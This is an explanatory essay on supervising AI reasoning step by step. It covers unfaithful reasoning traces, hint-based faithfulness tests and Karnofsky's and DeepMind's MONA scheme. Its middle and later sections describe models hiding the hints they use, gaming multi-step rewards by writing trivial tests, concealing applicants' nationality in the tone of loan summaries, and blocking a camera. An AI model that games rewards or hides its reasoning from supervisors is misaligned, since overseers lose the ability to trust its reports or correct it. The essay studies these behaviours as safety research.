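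Someone also has to check that the formal claim matches the real question. Suppose a model translating Anna's problem adds the assumption "the friend has a £10 voucher too". The program will then correctly prove from that assumption that Anna pays £10. A person can catch this by comparing the translation with the original. In medicine, there is no agreed formal version of a claim such as "this trial's risk of bias is acceptable". Writing one would mean stating the threshold, which the expert may be unable to do.

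### What replaces the expert's judgement

The argument from tacit expertise doesn't apply when a program labels a step by counting how many continuations from it reach the correct answer. The argument's third premise was that judging a step requires being able to state the standard, but the program uses no standard for steps at all. It can still give a high score to the kind of choice that mathematicians make by feel, even if they can't explain it.

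Requiring a known answer is a serious limitation, however. Ought wanted to supervise steps partly because nobody can observe the outcomes of many important tasks in time. A model could write eight continuations of a forecast about a vaccine's effects over several decades, but there would be no known answer to compare them with.

Ought's other reason was to avoid an outcome measure that could be gamed, and labels computed from outcomes reintroduce one. Uesato and colleagues imagined an assistant that nudges users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the measure is users' eventual satisfaction, continuations that follow a nudge will succeed more often, so the nudge will get a high label and also count as progress. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because a model can't change the right answer.

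A computer proof checker can check each step without knowing the outcome, and a model can't get it to accept a bad step through persuasion. But it works only on questions that someone can state in a formal language, which excludes most of medicine, law and policy.

Fan and colleagues' method might apply more widely, because their model needs known answers only during training and can then judge the steps of any solution, including one to an open problem. ProcessBench doesn't measure how reliable the model would be on open problems, since all of the benchmark's problems have reference answers. The weaker results on agent tasks give some reason for doubt. Outside mathematics and code, developers who want step labels for work with no checkable result still need a person or a model that can judge the step itself.

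## Whether a written trace shows the reasoning that produced the answer

A person who labels a reasoning step judges only its text, and a model can write a sound step that played no part in producing its answer. Researchers at Anthropic found a small, clear case of this in 2025 when they examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a second, more readable network that imitates the original model. Its parts, called features, often stand for something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". They mapped which features activated which others. In many of their examples, they also suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check that its output changed as they had predicted from the map.

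Claude worked on the sum along two paths at once:

- **Rough size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, writing that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They attribute the mismatch between this explanation and the method Claude used to its training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, but it learns to add through many small adjustments to its internal weights, which can produce any method that works. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another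 method that schools don't teach, in which a model adds 6 and 8 by solving several smaller sums in parallel. One shows that the total is even, and another shows that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

A labeller who read Claude's explanation of how it adds would rightly mark every step correct, because carrying is a valid way to add. But the developers could not learn from her labels how Claude actually adds.

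This is one example, and the method used gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude also wrote its explanation after giving a one-word answer. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15", it could have used the 15 while writing the rest.

In another of the study's examples, Claude's explanation matched its internal process. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure and pain under her right ribs, and Claude had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active, and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude's most likely question changed to one about appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

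### People who give the wrong reasons

People also give tidy explanations that don't match the real causes of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested that position had affected their choice.

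In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected words, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

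Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. Their best evidence is an experiment in which students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, some with two descriptive passages removed. The cuts made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet most readers of the full version thought the passages had increased it. Students who saw the passages only afterwards predicted almost exactly the same effects. An outsider could therefore have guessed what the readers reported, much as Claude's account of carrying could have come from any arithmetic textbook.

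The psychologists acknowledged weaknesses in these experiments. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that the stocking study tests for the wrong thing, because position was a cause of the decision and introspection can report only the deciding itself. A shopper who says that one pair felt smoother may be accurately reporting what she thought, even though the pair's position led her to think it.

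Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that how far you can trust an answer depends on when and how the question is asked. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud during a task voices it directly. Someone who explains herself later has to retrieve what she attended to, and if she never attended to what the question is about, she has to infer an answer. Many of the questions in the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were about things that participants could not have had in memory, such as how they would have reacted under different conditions.

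Reports made during a task can be very accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule before placing each card, and the placement matched the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud made people slower but didn't change their accuracy. Having to describe or explain their thoughts did change their accuracy, usually for the better.

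Thinking aloud still leaves things out, and practice makes this worse because people no longer attend to steps that have become automatic. In one experiment, people who learned pairs of words using a linking word reported using the link less often after ten extra rounds of practice. Something similar may explain some of what Clark's surgeons omitted. Ericsson and Simon endorse an older remark that a record of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

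There is some reason to trust a reasoning trace that comes before the answer more than Claude's account of carrying, because the trace resembles thinking aloud rather than a later explanation. But Ericsson and Simon's argument depends on how human short-term memory works, so researchers have had to test models separately.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can rarely trace a model's internal computation in enough detail to compare it with what the model wrote. The most common test of faithfulness therefore plants a cause and checks whether the trace mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version:

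1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to D.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

faithfulness = switches where the trace mentions the hint / all switches

If the model switches on 20 questions and mentions the professor in five of those traces, it scores 25 percent.

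In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested how often reasoning models mention the hints they use to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Both models had learned to write long traces before answering, and the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a labeller who trusted a trace for being thorough would often be wrong. When reinforcement learning made models rely on hints more, as a form of reward hacking, they mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

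Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, a little under 30 percent of the attempts with a hint. Scores ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did.

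These scores are mostly much higher than Anthropic's, but the two sets are hard to compare because the scores depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall scores as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. The newest models Young tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the results don't cover the strongest commercial models now in use.

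A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning traces but in only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. This is a crude measure, since the word "professor" can appear in a trace without any statement that the professor changed anything. Still, the gap is large enough to matter for the rubric judges that read only a model's final answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems with ordinary questions that had no artificial hints planted in them. Some models had a consistent bias that never appeared in their traces, and some used plainly illogical shortcuts to simplify a problem. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still had some of these problems.

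A trace may be partly true even when the score on the hint test is low. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and the critique of the stocking study suggests how. The professor's opinion might make the model reconsider D and find reasons for it, and those reasons might then produce the answer.

If the hint is wrong, a trace that argues for it usually has to contain a bad step, which a competent labeller can find without knowing about the hint. If the hint is right, every step may be sound. The labeller will then mark them all positive, even though the model might have argued just as fluently for a wrong answer if the professor had suggested one.

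### When the model needs to write

The main objection to drawing general conclusions from hint tests is that copying a professor's answer takes no reasoning, so the model doesn't need a trace to do it. But if a problem requires 20 dependent calculations, a model that can't do them all internally has to write down intermediate results and use them. On this view, traces are least reliable on easy tasks, where they matter least.

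Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much models need to write. They wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped the model after 16 tokens, only a few words. They compared these forced answers with those the models gave after reasoning step by step and those the models gave when asked for the answer alone.

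Many models reasoned anyway when asked for the answer alone. On competition mathematics, 29 models with downloadable weights did this often enough for the team to compare all three conditions on the questions where it happened:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Forced to answer within 16 tokens | 17.7% |
| Asked for the answer alone, but wrote at length | 38.0% |
| Asked to reason step by step | 46.9% |

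Writing more than doubled the number of correct answers. Models were more likely to write at length on harder questions, with the odds rising by about 11 percent for every ten points of difficulty. Even Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship with its built-in reasoning switched off, scored 16 percentage points higher on competition mathematics when it reasoned in writing than when it had to answer at once.

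So on hard mathematics, the written trace helps produce the answer, but that doesn't show which parts of the trace matter. Young describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude's traces short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the trace varied a lot between tasks.

You could run the same test on Anna's tickets by changing "the voucher leaves £20" to "the voucher leaves £24" and letting the model finish. If it answers £12, it used the changed figure. If it still answers £10, the written step may not have affected the answer, or the model may have corrected the error, as happened in some of the continuations from "five tickets cost £35".

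A model also may not need its trace even when the question is hard. Young's set included 198 graduate-level science questions, but a model given a hint can answer them by copying a letter. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if the model finds a shortcut to the reward, and in that situation Anthropic's researchers found almost no mention of the hints. The objection holds for problems the model has to work through, but it gives little reassurance about reward hacking, because the model has found a way to skip that work.

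### When putting it into words makes things worse

For some tasks, writing out the steps doesn't help and can do harm. Psychologists have studied this in people since 1990, when Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed volunteers a video of a staged bank robbery. Half then wrote a description of the robber, while the others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were about 25 percent worse at picking him out of a line-up. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

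Later studies found smaller effects, so a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and line-up (Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin, 2014, *Registered replication report*). In the first version, 31 laboratories accidentally reversed the order of two tasks, so people described the robber immediately and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. They were only 4 percent less likely to choose him than people who had listed countries and capitals. In the second version, 22 laboratories used the intended order, in which people did the crossword first and described the robber just before the line-up, and the effect was 16 percent.

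The effect is therefore real but smaller than the original study suggested, and it depends heavily on timing. The effect also fits Polanyi's point about the British police file of facial features. Words can describe the length of a nose or the colour of hair, but people seem to recognise a face by something finer.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models with and without written reasoning on six kinds of task that people do worse when they think in words. They wanted to find out whether the models have the same weakness.

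One task used artificial grammars, each a hidden diagram of which letters may follow which. The model received 15 letter strings that fit the diagram and had to classify a new string as fitting or not. The wrong strings differed from right ones by a single letter, and guessing would score 50 percent. People can learn to do this fairly well without being able to state the rules.

| Model | Answer alone | With written reasoning |
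|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

On a sample of 440 strings, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 percent, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94 percent. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two models, but GPT-4o's own 23-point drop when it reasoned first must come from the reasoning.

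Two of the other tasks gave similar results. In one, models had to match a photograph of a face to another picture of the same person, among people with the same hair, eye colour and age group. Written reasoning lowered the scores of all six models tested. In the other, models learned labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. Written reasoning made every model slower to learn the labels, by as much as 331 percent.

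Reasoning did no consistent harm on the remaining three tasks. It generally helped models to spot contradictions between statements, perhaps because their training covered more formal logic than most volunteers have learned. It also helped them to choose between options with many features, since a model's context can hold the whole list, which is more than a person can keep in mind. It made little difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. People do better at that puzzle by imagining the movement, which these models probably can't do.

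In Liu and colleagues' results, reasoning does harm where the useful pattern is hard to put into words, or where putting it into words leads the model towards a rule that is too simple. The results don't support a general claim that intuition is better than reasoning.

### Do newer models still do worse?

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4o was generally more accurate at artificial grammars than o3-mini, a reasoning model. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models without built-in reasoning were consistently better than reasoning models at inferring hidden rules from examples.

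The results from 2026 are more mixed. On *SyntaxBench* (October 2026), which tests operations on the individual characters of a string, Qwen3.6-27B was given one example and scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it. Reasoning made essentially no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks that the model already did almost perfectly. On the trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped when the model had to consider what a speaker really meant. It sometimes hurt on questions of everyday physics, where the model's first answer was right and further reasoning led it to a wrong one. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning went with more mistakes about what other people believe, and limiting its length helped. But models probably write more when they are already struggling, so the length may not have caused all of those mistakes.

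Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, started from Liu and colleagues' idea that reasoning interferes with associations a model has learned from statistics. They asked models to pair names with words, for example "Ben" or "Julia" with words about careers and families. A score of 1 meant every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 meant no bias. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18 but left the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 almost unchanged. It did not have this effect on associations unrelated to social groups, which it should also have weakened if it weakened learned associations in general. The drop looks more like a result of how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to treat stereotypes.

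None of these studies repeats Liu and colleagues' face task on a flagship model from late 2026. Comparing a model's performance with and without reasoning is also getting harder. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so researchers have to ask for a short answer or write the start of the answer themselves. Verbal reasoning still hurts some recent models on some tasks, but how much it hurts the strongest ones is unknown.

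### What a reward on the trace can change

If developers gave Claude a point for each correct step in its explanation of 36 + 59, it would get full marks from the start for saying that it carried the 1, so the reward would create no pressure to change the two paths that produce the answer. Training would reinforce an explanation that is valid arithmetic but doesn't describe how Claude added the numbers.

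Step rewards can do more when the answer depends on the trace. If a model has to write down that the voucher leaves £20 before it can work out what Anna pays, making that step more reliable also makes the answer more reliable. Setlur and colleagues improved accuracy by rewarding progress, which shows that step rewards can change more than the wording. Their gains were in mathematics, where Ariel and colleagues found that writing matters most.

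Training a model against reasoning that looks bad can make that reasoning less visible.

The premises of the argument about tacit expertise leave out this problem. Premise 5 requires someone or something that can judge the steps, but even a perfect judge isn't enough if the written steps did not produce the answer. Neither a more skilled labeller nor a better written standard would fix that.

A model can also have something like tacit knowledge. On the grammar task, GPT-4o sorted strings well when it simply answered, and much worse when it had to give reasons. If labellers rewarded it for well-argued steps on such a task, they would be training it to use its weaker method. A developer with an answer key would do better to reward only the answers. Without an answer key the choice is harder, since a supervisor can't check an accurate verdict that comes with no reasons. A hospital might reasonably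 accept a somewhat less accurate model if a doctor could then catch its mistakes, but a 23-point drop in accuracy would be too large.

Faithfulness also matters less when the written steps are enough to support the answer. A reader can use Claude's explanation to confirm that 36 and 59 make 95, even though Claude added them another way. Most medical reasoning can't be checked like this. Suppose a referral letter ends with "probably dehydration", and the model lists the patient's low blood pressure, her dry mouth and the hot weather before agreeing. Each observation may be true and relevant, and a specialist might approve them all. But they don't prove the diagnosis, and the specialist would weigh them differently if she knew that the model had taken the diagnosis from the letter.

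## Approving proposed actions without seeing the reasoning

A supervisor who can't trust a model's account of its reasoning could ignore the account and judge only what the model proposes to do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has described a version of process supervision like this. He says he got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The model may reason for hours in a form nobody can read. Neither the model nor the supervisor has to state the procedure they follow, but the supervisor must recognise a good proposal before anyone has tried it.

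### Karnofsky's version

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes understood the scheme only after many hours of discussion with Karnofsky. He sets it out in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, roughly as follows:

1. The model thinks for up to some maximum time without contact with the outside world. It may read a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send anything out.
2. It proposes one action, such as sending a particular email to a particular address.
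3. For a small share of proposals, the developers pause the system and a supervisor scores the proposal without carrying it out.
4. The developers train the model on that score, and the update affects only the thinking that led to this proposal.

Karnofsky specifies in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies* that when there is no audit, the system carries out the action without a training update.

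The model therefore never gets a reward for what happens after it acts. Suppose it writes a shop's marketing emails and happens to mention a deadline that doesn't exist, and sales go up. Outcome supervision would reinforce the false deadline even if nobody had noticed why sales rose. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the extra sales don't affect the reward, and the email scores well only if a supervisor who reads it before it is sent thinks it is good.

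As Byrnes reads it, Ought's plan depends on keeping each unreadable stretch of reasoning short. Karnofsky's plan doesn't, so an unfaithful trace is much less of a problem for it.

The model still has an incentive to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expects its explanations of them to become more elaborate, and to become disinformation wherever the supervisor can't check them. He accepts Karnofsky's view that this is less dangerous than a model learning by trial and error that manipulating people in the real world works. He also thinks a capable model could develop long-term goals of its own under this scheme, and that preventing this would require another method.

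### Two training objectives

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) formalized the idea and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the supervisor.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the model's first action towards whatever gives the highest expected value of

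r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the supervisor's approval, a:

r₁ + a₁

She sets the approval by estimating, without seeing the consequences, how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The second action gets r₂ + a₂, and so on. Every step still gets a reward, but that reward does not include the scores of later steps.

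In this example, a model writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. The developers score the tests for correctness and the program by the share of those tests it passes. The numbers below are invented, with γ set to 1 and the test score given a tenth of the weight, as in one of DeepMind's experiments.

| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Expected score for the program | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
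|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| One very easy test, ten times | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes this incentive, but it favours the varied tests only if the supervisor approves of variety.

Both kinds of training in this example score every step, so scoring each step isn't enough to remove the problem. If earlier steps also get credit for the rewards of later ones, training still reinforces early steps that set up high scores later. Approval also must not depend on outcomes, which rules out progress rewards and labels computed by counting successful continuations.

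### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three small tasks in which a model could cheat over multiple steps. In each, they used the same scores to train models with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

| Task | Where the approval came from | Ordinary training produced | MONA produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | A language model that checked whether each test was valid and correct | Trivial tests and bad code | Better tests and working code |
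| Summarise a loan application, then decide | A language model that penalised references to nationality | Decisions based on hidden nationality | Decisions that ignored nationality |
| Push a box into a hole under a camera | A calculation from a policy that already did the task properly | A blocked camera and two boxes in the hole | One box in the hole |

The coding task used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each problem and then the code. It was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was repeating a single trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It scored better than the MONA model on self-written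 tests but worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Ten runs of each method gave the same pattern.

In the loan task, the researchers invented applications in which every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English applicant did. An applicant's income and expenses pointed to the right decision only 70 percent of the time. The model first summarised the application, with penalties for mentioning nationality, and then decided from that summary. It earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so without using nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

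The ordinary model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered a penalty, because it hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had "very little disposable income". Switching nationalities in this way made the ordinary model's decisions much worse but did not affect those of the MONA model, which scored about 0.4.

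A labeller who read those summaries would probably have approved most of the sentences, since each gave a defensible view of the same finances. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect that Gemini's earlier training had already made it reluctant to bring up nationality, which would explain why it hid nationality even without a penalty.

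The third task used a four-by-four grid with two boxes. Each box pushed into the hole earned a point, and a camera ended the game when it detected one going in. The ordinary program learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, MONA did the task less reliably. Up to a point, letting the program look a few steps ahead restored its performance without bringing back the cheating.

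Trying to make approval more accurate by basing it on outcomes can backfire, even if the outcomes are simulated. In one variation of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The hidden use of nationality came back, because the summary's warm or cold tone swayed the frozen copy too. Approval therefore has to reflect whether an action seems good to the supervisor.

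### What the approval was worth

No person supplied the approval in any of these tasks. Two of the approval signals came from language models applying short written instructions, and the third came from a calculation that already contained the right answer. The experiments are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to cheat over several steps, but they don't test whether an expert can judge how useful a proposal in her own field will turn out to be.

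*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with approval learned by a program. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to proper behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates was the reward.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
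| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows are figures DeepMind had released. The bottom row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's version. The zero in that row isn't reassuring because, as Heath acknowledges, a program that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. With longer training, the program might have become competent or learned to cheat. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents, but the experiments so far haven't established how good the approval has to be.

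### The aircraft bolts

Byrnes thinks the scheme would be safe in the narrow sense Karnofsky intends but close to useless for difficult work. He imagines a model designing an aeroplane that proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but the supervisor would have to understand a good deal of metallurgy and most of the design so far to know that.

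She could look into this one email and decide that it is reasonable. But training requires more, because the model is rewarded for her score rather than for the aeroplane. Her scoring has to be good enough to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand, or a million, similar-looking ones.

Suppose the model could send 1,000 sensible-looking enquiries, of which one would help the project, and the supervisor judges any enquiry correctly 95 percent of the time. She would very probably approve the useful one, but she would also approve about 50 of the 999 useless ones, so only about 2 percent of the enquiries she approved would help. If all approved enquiries earned the same reward, training would not favour the useful one over the others she approved. A finer score would help only if it ranked the useful enquiry highest. If a useless one looked slightly more impressive, training would favour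 that one instead.

This somewhat underestimates the model. A language model that has learned from engineers' writing won't pick from the list at random, and its first idea may well be the useful one. But the reward does nothing to preserve this tendency once another kind of proposal starts to score higher.

OpenAI's labellers had a mild form of this problem when they approved one next step at a time, before seeing the finished solution. OpenAI avoided it by having them mark finished solutions instead. Someone who must approve an email before it is sent has no finished result to judge.

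Byrnes thinks enquiries are an especially bad case, because their value depends on what the model doesn't know. In another of his examples, a model designing a laser sensor asks to buy a $225 safety standard, apparently because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. It may already know the answer, but the supervisor can judge only whether she would be unsure in its place, so the model learns to ask for whatever she would expect a confused designer to need.

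In these examples, the model has tacit knowledge of the project from weeks of work on it, and the supervisor doesn't. It does no harm that she can't explain her own judgments. An experienced engineer can approve the question about the bolts because it seems to her worth asking. The problem arises when she has no intuition about the question either way.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a good action that experts would have rejected is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A supervisor scoring moves before they were played would probably have given it a low score.

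Byrnes uses the move as an example of what approval rules out. Farquhar and colleagues agree, writing that it would be difficult, "if not impossible", for MONA to produce such a move, but the two sides disagree about how much this matters.

In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a strange move that wins is a good move. Outside games, scoring is rarely that reliable. If an incomprehensible action earns a high reward, the model may have found something people had missed or a flaw in the scoring, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a supervisor often can't tell which. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post, also called *MONA*, compares the actions people can evaluate to the area under a spotlight. Most research on supervision aims to expand the range of actions people can evaluate, while the MONA method is meant to keep the model within that range.

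A model can outperform the supervisor who approves its actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the result an expert would expect from taking over after the action, a model that always picks the best-scoring action does at least as well as the expert. For example, a chess master who can't say how she chooses moves might still be able to rate the positions they lead to. A model that checked every legal move against her ratings could beat her, because it would never overlook one. However, the proof assumes that her estimates are accurate for every option, including strange ones she has never seen, and this would be hard to achieve with a thousand similar proposals.

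### Longer audits, AI assistants and accepting the cost

One answer to Byrnes is to put more work into each judgement. The supervisor can take her time because she audits only a few proposals, and does so during training. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah would allow thousands of hours of research into a single action, or a forecasting exercise. For the bolts, she might spend a week with the design files and a metallurgist. Byrnes agrees that this would help, but thinks an adequate audit would require the supervisor to redo a large part of the project.

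The objection is much weaker for everyday tasks. A commenter on the blog post gives the example of an assistant booking a restaurant table. If the supervisor carelessly approves a click on "Menu", she can see the mistake at the next step, approve going back, and then approve a click on "Book". The assistant wastes some time but gets the table. The commenter would let the supervisor see the immediate result of each click, which seems a sensible relaxation of the rule against looking at consequences.

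For the harder cases, another participant suggests having two models argue over which of two next steps is better until a person is convinced. One model might point out that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier. DeepSeek's experience with proofs gives this some support, since its team found that people could check a stated objection more easily than find one. As under OpenAI's labelling rules, the person would also mark down any leap she couldn't follow until the model split it into smaller steps. That might let her approve a move 37 if its reasons can be broken up and explained in advance, but it wouldn't help with a good action whose reasons the model can't put into words either.

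Relying on predictions of how well an output will do can again lead a supervisor to reward a trick she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a supervisor who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will score. The traders notice a hidden clue about nationality in the summary and correctly predict a high score, but they don't explain why. The supervisor then approves the summary without understanding why it will score well.

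The remaining answer is to accept a less capable model. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still mostly detect and correct cheating. They intend it for systems well beyond human ability, where it may be worth losing some brilliant actions to avoid training in harmful ones that nobody can recognise. Byrnes calls the loss of capability "potentially infinite", meaning that such a system might achieve nothing significant. He bases this on his expectations about how advanced AI will work, and says that people who expect something closer to today's language models may reach a different conclusion.

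His argument looks strongest for long projects in which the model builds up knowledge its supervisor lacks. It is weaker where a specialist can take in the whole situation. A doctor asked to approve a scan can read the patient's notes in a few minutes, and she may know at once that the scan is pointless, even if she cannot give a rule for her judgment.

### Rebuilding judgement from small questions

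If no single supervisor can see why a proposal is good, perhaps many people could work it out between them. This is the hope behind factored cognition, Ought's name for its method of splitting a long task into small, separate questions. The email about the bolts might become:

- Does tempering temperature affect how this kind of bolt fails?
- How close do the loads in the design come to the bolt's limit?
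- Has the supplier already given the figure?
- Would a different answer change the choice of bolt?

A metallurgist could answer the top question without having seen the aeroplane, and a clerk could answer the one about the supplier. If all the answers were favourable, a supervisor with no feel for aircraft design could approve the email for good reasons. But somebody still has to think of these four questions rather than many others. Ought treats that as another task to delegate, but it may be the task that needs an expert in aircraft design.

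Ought tried the idea with people before it had language models good enough to take part. In its relay programming experiments, each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left their code and notes for the next person. Teams solved some of the puzzles. The experiments tested whether people can hand over unfinished reasoning, which is very different from reconstructing an expert's judgement.

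*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a later experiment by Ought that came closer to step-by-step supervision. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument held up, without seeing the review or the other steps. Combining these judgements exposed some of the false claims, because their arguments contained an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. Film reviews take no special training to understand, so the disagreement may have come more from the missing context than from anything participants couldn't put into words. Ought expected clearer guidelines to help.

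A harder question is whether intuition can be divided into small questions at all. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had little formal training, filled notebooks with thousands of results, mostly without proofs, and said that a goddess showed him formulas in dreams. It is unclear whether any number of ordinary mathematicians, each answering one small question, could have found the same results.

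They would only need to reach the same formulas, not copy whatever went on in his head. Later mathematicians did prove most of the formulas in ordinary explicit steps, but they started with the formula in front of them. People can divide up the work of proving a formula, check it and pass it on. Picking that formula out from the countless others that nobody would want to prove is the problem of the thousand enquiries again, and answering small questions about each candidate could take longer than anyone has. Factored cognition therefore looks more promising as a way to check an intuition than as a way to replace one.

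Experts can sometimes judge a result without seeing the reasoning behind it. In 1913 Ramanujan sent some of his formulas to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. Hardy proved a few of them with effort. He couldn't prove others, but decided they had to be true because nobody could have had the imagination to invent them. He was approving results without seeing the reasoning, by a standard he could hardly have written down. He also found mistakes in some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers. Two other eminent mathematicians had reportedly returned Ramanujan's papers without comment.
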